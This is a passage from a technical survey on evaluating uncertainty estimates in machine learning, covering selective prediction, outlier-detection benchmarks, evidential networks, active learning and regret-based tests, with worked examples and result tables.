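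Traub and colleagues also rejected the alternatives. Subtracting the best possible area did not completely remove the effect of accuracy, as intended, and the normalised area still put too much weight on confident errors. The share of correctly ordered pairs ignored accuracy, and proper scoring rules such as the Brier score also depended on calibration. They instead divide the loss on accepted inputs by the number of all inputs rather than the number accepted. The area under this new curve is the average risk that a randomly chosen input leads to an undetected error. In the example it is 0.24 for the first ordering and 0.28 for the second, which agrees with the count of pairs. In a benchmark of 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching to this area substantially changed the rankings on five.

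Whether the extra weight on confident errors is a flaw depends on the use. A hospital that plans to automate only the most certain tenth of its scans should be especially worried about an error on the scan ranked most certain. However, the ordinary area weights coverages of 1 per cent and 90 per cent equally, and few users would choose to operate at 1 per cent. Proposition 1 still holds for the new area, because the weights also decrease along the ordering, so the best order is still by expected loss. The choice of area matters when comparing imperfect orderings.

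### What ordinary labels can establish

The expected loss at an input cannot be observed, but the right uncertainty score can still get the best result on a test with one label per input. Pignet, Regniez and Klein (2025), in *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring*, prove this for two-class problems. They study the share of correctly ordered pairs, the probability that a random correct prediction has lower uncertainty than a random wrong one. An uncertainty score maximises this share if and only if it ranks inputs by their true probability of error, apart from exceptions of probability zero.

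Random outcomes average out over many pairs of inputs. If one input has a 30 per cent chance of error and another has 10 per cent, the chance that only the first is wrong is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the chance that only the second is wrong is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. Ranking the first as more uncertain will therefore be right in about 79 per cent of the cases where only one is wrong.

Pignet and colleagues also prove that the true probability of error is useful for selecting inputs. A user can vary a threshold on it to obtain sets of inputs with a range of chosen error rates. No other score achieves the same error rates with sets that are always at least as large and sometimes larger.

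A second proposed score replaces "right or wrong" with 1 minus the probability the model gave to the actual label. This changes the optimum to 1 minus the probability the model gives to the class that is truly most likely. Suppose a patient has a 70 per cent chance of disease and the model says 40 per cent, so it predicts that the patient is healthy. The true probability of error is 0.7, while the new optimum is 0.6. The second score is meant to identify predictions that differ from the best possible decision and to discount those that are right only by luck.

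These theorems identify the best score but do not guarantee that a test ranks two imperfect scores correctly. Pignet and colleagues examined this in experiments where they knew the true probabilities or could estimate them from repeated human labels. For each model, they measured how closely its uncertainty ranking agreed with the ranking by true probability of error. They then correlated this agreement, across models, with the share of correctly ordered pairs:

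| Data | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Synthetic, two overlapping Gaussians | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10H photographs | 0.65 |
| ImageNet photographs with new labels | 0.996 |
| OASST2 texts | 0.83 |

The tests used 116 models on the two photograph datasets and 70 on the texts. The correlation on CIFAR-10H, with a confidence interval of 0.54 to 0.75, is low enough that the label-based test could easily rank two similar models in the wrong order. On CIFAR-10H, the second score had almost no correlation with agreement on the probability of error, but a correlation of 0.96 with agreement on its own optimum. Switching a benchmark from one score to the other could therefore lead to quite different conclusions.

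Pignet and colleagues also state a formula linking the area under the risk–coverage curve to the share of correctly ordered pairs, P, and the accuracy, a:

$$\text{area} = (1-a)^2 + 2(1-P)\,a(1-a).$$

They conclude that, for a fixed predictor, benchmarks based on the area and on P must agree. This is true of the area that Traub and colleagues proposed, which is exactly half of this expression for a large test set, but not of the ordinary area. For a classifier with a 30 per cent error rate and all its errors ranked last, the expression gives 0.09, but the ordinary area is 0.05. In the five-prediction example above, the ordinary area and P rank two orderings in opposite ways.

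### Differences that leave the curve unchanged

With two classes, the standard measures of total uncertainty are interchangeable. If p is the average probability of the positive class, the three measures are H(p), 2p(1 − p) and min(p, 1 − p). All three increase as p approaches one half, so they rank inputs identically and give the same curve. A two-class benchmark therefore cannot show whether entropy is better than the zero-one measure. This equivalence does not extend to the epistemic parts, or to losses that treat the classes differently. For example, the doctor in the earlier treatment example has unequal losses and is most uncertain at p = 0.1, so she would rank patients differently.

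The curve also stays the same under any change to the uncertainty values that preserves their order. Suppose three predictions have true error probabilities of 0.01, 0.20 and 0.40, and an estimator reports these values correctly. Squaring them gives 0.0001, 0.04 and 0.16. Both sets of values produce the same curve, area and share of correctly ordered pairs. But a hospital that accepts any prediction with a stated error probability below 5 per cent would accept only the first prediction under the original values. Under the squared values, it would also accept the second, which has a true error probability of 20 per cent.

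Pignet and colleagues regard the test's insensitivity to calibration as an advantage, because a score can rank predictions well without being calibrated. That is reasonable if the user will choose the threshold on labelled data from the same population or abstain on a fixed share of inputs. If the user will compare the scores with a cost or a legal limit, the evaluator also has to check calibration.

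### Guessing by language models

Language models can also abstain by saying that they do not know an answer. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions, measures how often they guess instead. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that the rate was 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both OpenAI models run at their maximum effort setting. Astra therefore abstained on only 41 per cent of the questions that it did not answer correctly.

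The hallucination rate differs from the error rate on accepted inputs, which also depends on how much the model knows. If a model with a hallucination rate of 59 per cent answers half of all questions correctly, it answers another 29.5 per cent wrongly, so its coverage is 79.5 per cent and 37 per cent of its answers are wrong. If it answers 70 per cent correctly, only 20 per cent of its answers are wrong. Astra's accuracy was second only to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A model that always abstains has a hallucination rate of zero, which is one reason to report accuracy separately. In the overall index that Artificial Analysis (2026) released in October, accuracy on this benchmark counts for 10 per cent and avoiding hallucination for 5 per cent.

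The benchmark also measures each model at only one point on its risk–coverage curve, set by the model's own tendency to answer or abstain. A model may guess often because its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones, or because it answers even when its confidence is low. A stricter confidence threshold would help only in the second case. To tell the cases apart, an evaluator would need the whole curve, which requires an answer and a confidence value for every question, including those on which the model abstained.

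## Outlier detection as a test

Tests of selective prediction normally draw their inputs from the same population as the training data. A deployed classifier also receives inputs that its training did not cover, such as a photograph of a dog sent to a skin lesion classifier. Outlier detection tests whether an estimator gives such inputs higher uncertainty than normal ones. Researchers use it mainly to judge epistemic uncertainty.

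### The benchmark

An experimenter trains a classifier on one dataset, mixes its test inputs with outliers from another dataset, and ranks them all by epistemic uncertainty. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that a random outlier has higher uncertainty than a random normal input, with ties counting one half. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average and a perfect one scores 1. Selective prediction uses the same measure, but compares wrong predictions with correct ones instead of outliers with normal inputs.

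A detector with a high AUROC can still produce many false alarms. If the uncertainties of normal inputs and outliers follow bell curves of the same width and the AUROC is 0.95, a threshold that catches 95 per cent of the outliers also flags about 25 per cent of the normal inputs. Many benchmarks also report this false-alarm rate.

Results used to be hard to compare because papers chose their own outliers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, fix the datasets for several image classifiers, two of which are shown here:

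| Training data | Near outliers | Far outliers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, scenes |
| ImageNet | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O |

For CIFAR-10, near outliers are photographs of other kinds of object, while far outliers differ in both content and style. ImageNet has 1,000 varied classes, so it is hard to judge which outliers are close to them in content. Zhang and colleagues instead sorted ImageNet's outlier sets into near and far by how well existing detectors did on them, so "far" means little more than that those detectors found the set easy.

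The benchmark's CIFAR-10 outlier sets leave out about 2,500 images that overlapped with the normal classes. Earlier researchers had often tuned their detectors on the test outliers, so the benchmark supplies separate outliers for tuning, from classes that do not appear in the test. None of the nearly 40 methods compared was best on every dataset.

Scores on CIFAR-10 are now high. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) compared seven methods that produce credal sets, and the best had AUROCs of 0.93 on both near sets, 0.94 on scenes and 0.98 on house numbers.

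### The argument for the test

The case for judging epistemic uncertainty this way has four steps:

1. A model lacks knowledge about inputs far from its training data.
2. Epistemic uncertainty measures lack of knowledge.
3. Good epistemic estimates are therefore higher on outliers than on normal inputs.
4. An estimator that separates the two groups better therefore has better epistemic estimates.

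Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) give the first three steps in *probly*, a software package and benchmark, and call an input from an unseen distribution "the prototypical case of ignorance". *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, states the stronger expectation that epistemic uncertainty should be close to zero inside the training set and high outside it.

*Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* takes the fourth step and gives a reason for it. If a badly written digit could be a 4 or a 9, its aleatoric uncertainty is high, but its epistemic uncertainty should be low because the model has seen thousands of digits. An estimator that confuses the two kinds will rank such digits among the outliers and get a lower AUROC.

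The first step is convincing when the outlier belongs to a class the model has never seen, since none of the available labels is right. It is weaker when only the outlier's appearance is new. A model trained only on sharp photographs does not lack knowledge about blurred ones if it still recognises the dogs in them.

The fourth step has a bigger problem, because it reverses the third. Even if all good epistemic estimates flag outliers, other scores may flag them too. A rule that flags every greyscale image would separate CIFAR-10 from handwritten digits almost perfectly without estimating any model's epistemic uncertainty.

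### The best possible detector

Paplhám and colleagues object to the third step as well. They ask which score would be best at outlier detection if everything were known. Let p_id(x) be the density of normal inputs and p_ood(x) the density of outliers. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics from 1933, the best score is

$$s^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)} .$$

Flagging a small region of inputs catches some outliers and causes some false alarms. For any fixed allowance of false alarms, a detector catches the most outliers if it starts with the regions that have the highest ratio of outliers caught to false alarms. This ordering therefore also has the highest AUROC.

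The best outlier detector uses the ratio of an input's density under the outlier distribution to its density under the training distribution, and neither density depends on the labels or the loss. If somebody relabelled a set of animal photographs by background colour, a classifier trained on them would be uncertain about different images, but the best outlier detector would stay the same. The ratio also changes with the experimenter's choice of outliers, which doesn't affect a model's epistemic uncertainty at an input.

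The best score for detecting outliers is the ratio of their probability density to that of normal inputs, not rarity in the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which normal inputs follow a bell curve centred at 0 and outliers follow one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio is exp(2x − 2), which rises with x. An input at −3 is very rare among normal inputs but far rarer among outliers, so the best detector accepts it as normal. Ranking by the ratio gives an AUROC of 0.92, and ranking by rarity gives 0.86.

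### A numerical example

Suppose a model has learned from 100 scans of three kinds, A, B and C, including ten of kind B. The outliers are scans from a second hospital. The model estimates the probability of disease separately for each kind, starting from a uniform distribution Q over that probability. Epistemic uncertainty is the variance of the probability under the updated Q. In one version of the data, half the scans of each kind show disease. The other version differs only in that all ten scans of kind B show disease.

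| Kind | Training scans | Share of outliers | Density ratio | Variance, B mixed | Variance, B all diseased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10% | 0.17 | 0.0040 | 0.0040 |
| B | 10 | 5% | 0.50 | 0.0192 | 0.0059 |
| C | 30 | 85% | 2.83 | 0.0076 | 0.0076 |

The density ratio is highest for C. With mixed labels, the variance is highest for B, because the model was trained on few scans of that kind. Ranking by variance gives an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.79 for the ratio. The variance should be highest for B, so the lower AUROC is not due to a fault in the model's epistemic estimates.

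Changing only the labels, so that all the B scans show disease, lowers the variance for B below that for C and raises the AUROC to 0.79. The AUROC also depends on the loss. With log loss, the measure is mutual information, which is still higher for B than for C after the change (0.051 and 0.022 bits), so the AUROC stays at 0.72.

*Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) rejects outlier detection as a test of its epistemic estimates. In the case it studies, ignorance comes entirely from imprecise training labels, and all the test inputs come from the training distribution, so there are no outliers to detect.

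### What happens as the training data grow

Paplhám and colleagues add that epistemic uncertainty vanishes as the training data grow, whereas the density ratio does not. Li and colleagues imagine a model trained on unlimited normal data. The model becomes certain of its parameters and its epistemic uncertainty goes to zero, but outliers still exist, so they argue that epistemic uncertainty is the wrong score for detecting them.

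This is a good argument about the limit, but it proves less about finite data, because the AUROC depends only on the ranking. With 10,000 scans in the same proportions and mixed labels, all the variances in the example would be roughly a hundred times smaller, but their order and the AUROC of 0.72 would stay the same.

Outlier detection also depends on where the uncertainty shrinks. If the second hospital had a fourth kind of scan that was missing from the training data, its variance would stay at 0.083, the value for a uniform Q, however many scans of the other kinds the model was trained on. More data would then make such outliers easier to detect. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) states the general condition that, as data accumulate, the predictions of the remaining plausible models must agree on normal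 inputs but still differ on outliers.

A neural network may not meet this condition, because what it learns about one kind of input also changes its predictions for others. Li and colleagues trained a linear layer to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks from the features of an existing network, and estimated the layer's uncertainty with a Laplace approximation. As they added training data, the approximate posterior contracted and outlier detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single model. However, they modelled uncertainty only in the last layer, so the candidate models had few ways to agree on the training classes and still differ on other inputs. The members of a deep ensemble might continue to disagree more about outliers as training data is added.

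### What detectors built from classifiers measure

Li and colleagues argue that outlier detectors built from a classifier measure the wrong thing. Some use the classifier's uncertainty about which of the known labels to assign. Others use the distance between an input's internal features and those of the training inputs. Training a classifier to tell cats from dogs does not require it to learn features that set aeroplanes apart, so either method may treat an aeroplane as a typical cat.

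In one experiment, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10 classified 95 per cent of test images correctly, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. A distance-based detector had an AUROC of only 0.54 for dogs.

Uncertainty-based detectors made both kinds of error on ImageNet, rejecting normal images and accepting outliers. Many normal images contain several objects and could reasonably have several labels. The classifiers were uncertain about these images, and the AUROC for separating them from a set of outliers was only about 0.6. The classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about normal images. Across 14 models, a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of normal images also accepted, on average, more than 60 per cent of outliers.

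The result for images with several labels is a weak objection to testing epistemic uncertainty, because the detectors used scores that include aleatoric uncertainty, such as the highest class probability and the entropy of the prediction. A supporter of the test can reply that one should therefore rank by epistemic uncertainty instead. The striped textures are a stronger objection. If every member of an ensemble has learned the same features, they may all be confidently wrong together, and their disagreement will be low. *Not Just How Much, But Where* similarly warns about the overconfidence of ReLU networks, a very common type, and limits its outlier experiments to comparing measures computed from the same predictions.

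Some apparent failures may also occur because the classifier generalises well. Li and colleagues report that a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted over 95 per cent of the inputs from a second dataset, SNLI, as normal. But SNLI contains the same task with different sentences. A model that does the task well on both datasets should be confident on both, and a low AUROC would not be evidence against its estimates of epistemic uncertainty.

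### Evidential deep learning

Evidential deep learning shows that a method can detect outliers well and still estimate epistemic uncertainty poorly. Since 2018, researchers have trained single networks to output a second-order distribution directly, which takes much less computation than training an ensemble. The output is usually a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter per class. The relative sizes of the parameters give the average prediction, and a larger sum means the distribution is more concentrated. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) notes that many papers called these networks state of the art at tasks such as outlier detection.

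Shen and colleagues worked out what the networks learn. They proved that a wide class of the training objectives push the network towards a fixed target,

$$\text{Dirichlet}\big(\alpha_0 + \theta^*(x)/\lambda\big),$$

where α₀ is usually a vector of ones, θ*(x) is the true distribution of the outcome, and λ is a setting that the researcher chooses before training. The number of training examples does not appear. Suppose the true probabilities of two classes are 0.7 and 0.3. With λ = 0.01, the target parameters are 71 and 31, and the standard deviation of the first class's probability is 0.045. With λ = 0.001 it is 0.014. These values are the same for a thousand training examples as for a billion, so they cannot express how much the data have taught the model.

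The theorem assumes that training reaches the best possible solution, but experiments on real images were consistent with it. As Shen and colleagues enlarged the training set, accuracy rose while mutual information on normal test images stayed almost constant. The aleatoric estimates changed with λ, although the randomness in the labels does not depend on it.

The networks could still detect outliers. Training pushes the sum of the parameters up to about 1/λ on normal inputs, and the sum may be lower on other inputs, especially if the training includes some outliers. Shen and colleagues point out that energy-based outlier detection, an established family of methods, trains classifiers towards nearly the same goal without any claim to measure epistemic uncertainty. Consistent with this, reducing λ generally improved outlier detection on CIFAR-10, although λ is unrelated to the model's epistemic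 uncertainty.

Their remedy is to use several models again, training each on a random part of the data, and then to train a single network to reproduce the spread of the models' predictions. The resulting epistemic uncertainty did fall as data grew, and outlier detection improved, particularly on CIFAR-100. The drawback is having to train the extra models.

More recent results have also weakened the claim that evidential networks are good detectors. In the ImageNet benchmark that Hofman, Damke and colleagues published in November 2026, two well-known evidential methods were among the worst at detecting far outliers. Even on a harder benchmark, though, an AUROC from one training run cannot show whether uncertainty falls with more data, and these methods had the same defect when they did well on smaller datasets. Checking for the defect requires retraining on more data and seeing whether the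 estimates fall.

### When flagging outliers is the purpose

Many users want to flag outliers as a goal in itself. For example, a hospital may want to stop its classifier from reporting on scans of the wrong organ. The AUROC directly measures how well a score separates those scans from ordinary ones, so the objections above are much weaker here. There is also much less reason to consider only epistemic uncertainty, since any score that separates the two groups could be used. The test outliers should resemble those the hospital expects to receive.

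The method that did best in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* compares the features of a test input with those of the training inputs and widens the credal set when they differ. The paper offers this as only a partial answer to Li and colleagues' objection. The method depends on the network's features, so it could miss outliers whose features look normal, such as the dogs that resembled cats.

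A user may also prefer a correct prediction to having the input flagged as an outlier. For example, scans from another hospital may look different but show the same diseases. Li and colleagues found that training a CIFAR-10 classifier to be uncertain on a set of outliers improved its detection of most new classes, but reduced its accuracy by more than 10 per cent on images of the original classes whose appearance had changed. One version of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark counts such images as normal, and all the current methods performed much worse on it.

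Detection can also be combined with the classifier's own errors. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, assign a cost c_r to rejecting a normal input and a cost c_o to classifying an outlier. If rejecting an outlier costs nothing and a share π of inputs are outliers, comparing the expected costs of the two actions gives the rule

$$\text{accept } x \quad\text{if}\quad r(x) + c_o\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)} < c_r ,$$

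where r(x) is the expected loss of the prediction if the input is normal. Take c_r = 0.2, c_o = 1 and π = 0.05. A scan with a 5 per cent risk of error and a density ratio of 1 scores 0.10, so the system accepts it. With a ratio of 4 it would score 0.26, and the system would reject it. The system would also reject a scan with a ratio of 0 and a 25 per cent risk of error.

Labels and losses now matter because they determine r(x). But r(x) is total uncertainty, the best score for abstention, so epistemic uncertainty still has no special role in the combined task. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) starts from similar penalties and also combines two scores, one for errors and one for outliers.

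Franc and colleagues illustrate the rule on synthetic data. They require the system to accept at least 70 per cent of normal inputs and at most 20 per cent of outliers, and measure its error rate on the normal inputs it accepts:

| Score | AUROC | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio only | 0.88 | 15.7% |
| Expected loss plus 0.2 × density ratio | 0.86 | 14.3% |
| Expected loss only | 0.76 | cannot meet the requirement |
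| Expected loss and density ratio, best weight | 0.88 | 13.3% |

The density ratio has a higher AUROC than the fixed mixture but leaves more errors, so a hospital that chose by AUROC would get the worse system. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, found a similar conflict between two real classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. One was better at detecting handwritten digits as outliers, but the other was better at ranking its own errors and scored higher when they evaluated both abilities together. In their wider tests, adding a specialised outlier score to ordinary confidence helped considerably with far outliers but only slightly with near ones.

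### Interpreting a high AUROC

A high AUROC is good evidence that an estimator can separate two particular datasets, but the result may not carry over to other outliers. Hofman and colleagues found that mutual information did best among three measures on CIFAR-10, but they caution that the AUROC reflects both the properties of a measure and the kind of shift in the test. An estimator that does well on several near and far sets is more likely to be useful against new outliers, but no fixed score can be best on every set because the density ratio differs for each one.

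A high AUROC shows that an estimator tends to rank outliers above normal inputs, but it gives much less information about the estimates on normal inputs. If an estimator assigns values between 0 and 0.1 to all normal inputs and values above 0.5 to all outliers, its AUROC is 1, even if the order among the normal inputs is random. A researcher who wants to know which normal inputs need more data, or where the model's regret is highest, has to test for that separately.

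## Whether the performance tests agree with one another

Judging uncertainty estimators by task performance gives a single answer only if the estimators that do well on one task also do well on the others. In 2022, researchers defined five tasks in which a useful uncertainty score ought to help, and found no statistically significant advantage for specialised methods over simple baselines on seven classification datasets. If that held generally, the choice of task would hardly matter, since no method would stand out on any task. Later comparisons, which covered more methods and larger datasets, did find differences, but the best method depended on the task.

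### Nineteen methods and thirteen tasks

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), tested nineteen methods on thirteen tasks using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On ImageNet, the methods started from the same pretrained network. For methods that produce a second-order distribution, the researchers tried up to fourteen uncertainty measures and used the best one for each task.

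Mahalanobis, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training images, detected outliers best on ImageNet. The outliers were lightly corrupted photographs, and Mahalanobis was the only method tuned on corruptions of that severity. Its advantage disappeared when the severity rose by one step. It also came last in selective prediction, and its scores were unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed about an image. For almost all the other methods, the correlation with annotator disagreement was between 0.37 and 0.46. Evidential networks were the best at giving their own errors high uncertainty, but they made more errors, so they did not lead in selective prediction.

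Across methods and formulas, performance on outlier detection correlated at −0.25 with performance on error detection and at −0.27 with performance on selective prediction. Some other pairs of tasks agreed much better. For example, the correlation between error detection and matching annotator disagreement was 0.76.

Part of the disagreement may be noise. In selective prediction, every method except Mahalanobis had an area under the accuracy curve above 0.91, and only a few beat an ordinary network. When methods are nearly tied on a task, small random differences in training decide their ranking, so it cannot agree closely with the ranking from another test. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* similarly found that outlier detection separated the representations more clearly than selective prediction did, even though all the representations came from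 the same predictions.

A single task may not give a stable verdict either. On nine of the thirteen tasks, the rank correlation between the results on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet was below 0.5. (A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.)

### Changing only the measure

Methods differ in their predictors as well as their uncertainty estimates. Hofman and colleagues removed this complication by applying three measures of epistemic uncertainty, based on log, Brier and zero-one loss, to the same predictions. The measure based on log loss is mutual information. Some of their AUROCs for outlier detection were:

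| Normal inputs | Outliers | Representation | Log | Brier | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Deep ensemble | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Deep ensemble | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | Laplace | 0.789 | 0.713 | 0.678 |
| ImageNet | House numbers | Dropout | 0.969 | 0.580 | 0.857 |
| Food-101 | CIFAR-100 | Dropout | 0.990 | 0.802 | 0.921 |

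Dropout here means making repeated predictions with a random part of the network switched off. Mutual information did best in all 23 combinations of dataset and representation tested. Second place varied. The Brier measure always beat the zero-one measure when the normal inputs came from CIFAR-10, but always lost to it when they came from Food-101, a set of food photographs.

The zero-one measure did best in active learning. Hofman and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits, clothing and medical images, starting with 100 to 1,000 labels. In each of 50 rounds, they labelled the inputs with the highest epistemic uncertainty, adding as many labels as they had started with. On the three datasets they discuss in most detail, the zero-one measure gave the lowest error for a given number of labels, and results on three other datasets supported this. They present the results as learning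 curves averaged over three runs, without a summary number, so the size of the gain is hard to judge.

In the earlier two-class ensemble, whose members gave one class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, mutual information was 0.09 bits and the zero-one measure was 0. If the members instead give probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, mutual information falls to 0.007 bits, but the zero-one measure rises to 0.05 because the members disagree about which class is more likely. Hofman and colleagues argue that a new label should resolve this kind of disagreement, because the learner's score is its error rate.

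A larger experiment on CIFAR-10 by Paplhám and colleagues gives this explanation little support. For nine of their methods, the epistemic estimate depended on the loss. Switching from log to zero-one loss improved the average accuracy during active learning for seven of the nine, but the mean change over all nine was only 0.002, compared with a typical standard deviation of 0.008 between training runs. The advantage of the zero-one measure may therefore be specific to the small networks and datasets in the earlier experiments.

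### Active learning without epistemic uncertainty

Active learning can serve as a test because more data can remove epistemic uncertainty, so a learner with good epistemic estimates should be able to choose which examples to label. The *probly* benchmark, which Hofman and colleagues published in November 2026, casts doubt on this reasoning. It compares each method's own uncertainty score with random selection and with margin sampling, which picks the inputs whose two most probable classes are closest in probability. Margin sampling uses only the averaged prediction, so it measures total uncertainty.

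On two tabular datasets, no method beat an ordinary network with margin sampling, and most did not beat an ordinary network with examples chosen at random for labelling. Total uncertainty consistently did better than epistemic uncertainty. The strongest methods were calibration methods, which adjust a single network's probabilities and so have no epistemic estimate. According to the benchmark paper, aleatoric uncertainty may help because it is high near the boundaries between classes, where labels are useful.

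On CIFAR-10, ensembles clearly beat the ordinary network. But even when the images to label were chosen at random, ensembles matched the ordinary network with margin sampling, so most of their lead came from better predictions. Anyone looking only at the final scores would have attributed that lead to the ensembles' uncertainty estimates.

These results are consistent with the earlier finding about zero-one loss, which came from comparing epistemic measures with one another. However, even the best epistemic measure may not be a good way to choose labels.

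The best methods differed again on the benchmark's other tasks. On ImageNet, a single network was highly competitive in selective prediction, but deep ensembles and several other methods clearly outperformed it at detecting far outliers.

### Testing estimates against regret

None of these comparisons directly tests regret, the avoidable part of the expected loss. Paplhám and colleagues add a test that does. The model abstains on the inputs with the highest epistemic uncertainty, and the evaluator plots the average regret on the remaining inputs against coverage. Each method's score is the area under this curve, normalised as in selective prediction, and lower is better. Ordering the inputs by true regret would give the best possible score.

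The test requires the true distribution of the outcome, and Paplhám and colleagues used repeated human labels for this. They used CIFAR-10H and eight image datasets from the DCIC collection, with subjects such as plankton, tree species and mouse bones. They also used APPA-REAL, a set of photographs for which several people guessed the age of each person shown. They tested fourteen methods, and a variant of one of them on DCIC. The networks were the same across tasks except in active learning, which required retraining with the labels selected by each method.

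On CIFAR-10H, six of the methods ranked as follows:

| Method | Near outliers | Active learning | Selective prediction (log) | Regret (log) | Regret (Brier) | Regret (zero-one) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| DDU | 2 | 13 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Evidential network | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 13 | 2 |
| Variational network | 9 | 14 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| SWAG | 11 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
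| SNGP | 12 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 11 | 11 |

DDU estimates how common an input's features were in training. A variational network learns a distribution for each of its weights, and SWAG fits a distribution to snapshots of the weights taken during training. SNGP replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

The deep ensemble ranks first on both outlier detection and active learning, but only eighth on regret under log loss. The table below gives the rank correlations over all methods. The DCIC column gives medians over the five datasets where repeated training runs produced consistent regret rankings.

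| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10H | DCIC | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret and near outliers | 0.18 | – | 0.64 |
| Regret and far outliers | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Regret and active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Regret and selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Far outliers and active learning | 0.35 | −0.21 | 0.31 |
| Near and far outliers | 0.92 | – | 0.74 |
| Regret, two training runs | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

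Random variation in training is unlikely to explain the disagreements, because the last row shows that on CIFAR-10H the rankings for outlier detection and active learning were about as repeatable as the regret ranking. But a correlation over fourteen methods is imprecise. If we treat the methods as a random sample, 0.18 is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.65. One poor method can also change the correlation considerably. NatPN, a variant of evidential learning, came last both at outlier detection and on regret. Without it, the published ranks give correlations of −0.03 for near outliers and −0.20 for far ones.

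The regret task also ranks estimators differently depending on the loss. Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 and the model assigns it 0.55. The regret is 0.42 bits under log loss and 0.245 under Brier loss, but zero under zero-one loss, because the model still picks the right class. On CIFAR-10H, the correlations between regret rankings under different losses were only 0.25 to 0.44. The zero-one regret ranking correlated more strongly with the near-outlier detection ranking (0.53) than with either of the other regret rankings.

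The evidential network came first under log loss, but its epistemic and aleatoric estimates ranked the test images almost identically, with a correlation of 0.999, so the result cannot show that it separated the two. The normalised area also measures only how well a method orders its own regret. Without normalisation, the evidential network had the largest area of all the methods, 0.81 compared with 0.11 for SWAG.

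### Why active learning gives a different ranking

The density-ratio argument already explains why the best outlier detector need not identify regret. For active learning, Paplhám and colleagues point to the best score for choosing a single label, which Roy and McCallum introduced in 2001 as expected error reduction. If D is the current training set, the score of a candidate input x is

$$s(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\theta^*(x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\,\text{regret}(x';D)-\text{regret}(x';D\cup\{(x,y)\})\,\big],$$

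where x′ is a random future input. This is the amount by which labelling x would reduce the regret on all future inputs, whereas the regret task concerns the current regret at x alone.

In the earlier example of hospital scans, kinds B and C have ten and thirty training scans respectively, with mixed labels. Their variances, 0.0192 and 0.0076, are also their expected regrets under squared error. One more label would lower these by 0.0015 for B and 0.00023 for C on average. If B makes up 1 per cent of future scans and C makes up 50 per cent, a label for C would lower the average regret over future scans almost eight times as much as a label for B, although B has the higher regret.

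Even this score is not optimal when the learner will request many labels, because an optimal choice would require considering every combination of inputs and possible labels. Mutual information is optimal for learning about the model's parameters from one label, but benchmarks measure accuracy after hundreds or thousands of labels.

Paplhám and colleagues also used the repeated labels to test active learning directly. They calculated the current model's true regret on every unlabelled image and used it to choose which images to label. If active learning were a good test of regret estimates, choosing by the true regret should have worked very well. On the seven DCIC datasets large enough for the test, it changed average accuracy by between −2.8 and +1.4 per cent relative to random selection when the training labels were full annotator distributions. With one label per image, it was worse than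 random selection on six of the seven, by as much as 7.4 per cent. Standard scores from the same network, such as the entropy of its prediction, did better than the true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons.

On APPA-REAL, using the true regret lowered the test error by 2.8 per cent compared with random selection, and by 7.5 per cent with one label per image. Regret can therefore help in choosing which labels to collect, but a method's success at active learning is poor evidence that it estimates regret well.

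Paplhám and colleagues compared 31 ways of choosing which CIFAR-10 images to label when training the same type of network. Under log loss, a better active-learning score correlated at 0.76 with lower average regret in the retrained models, but at only 0.17 with a better ordering of that regret. Under zero-one loss, the first correlation was 1.00, which is nearly true by definition because zero-one regret is the error rate minus a constant.

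### Why selective prediction usually agrees

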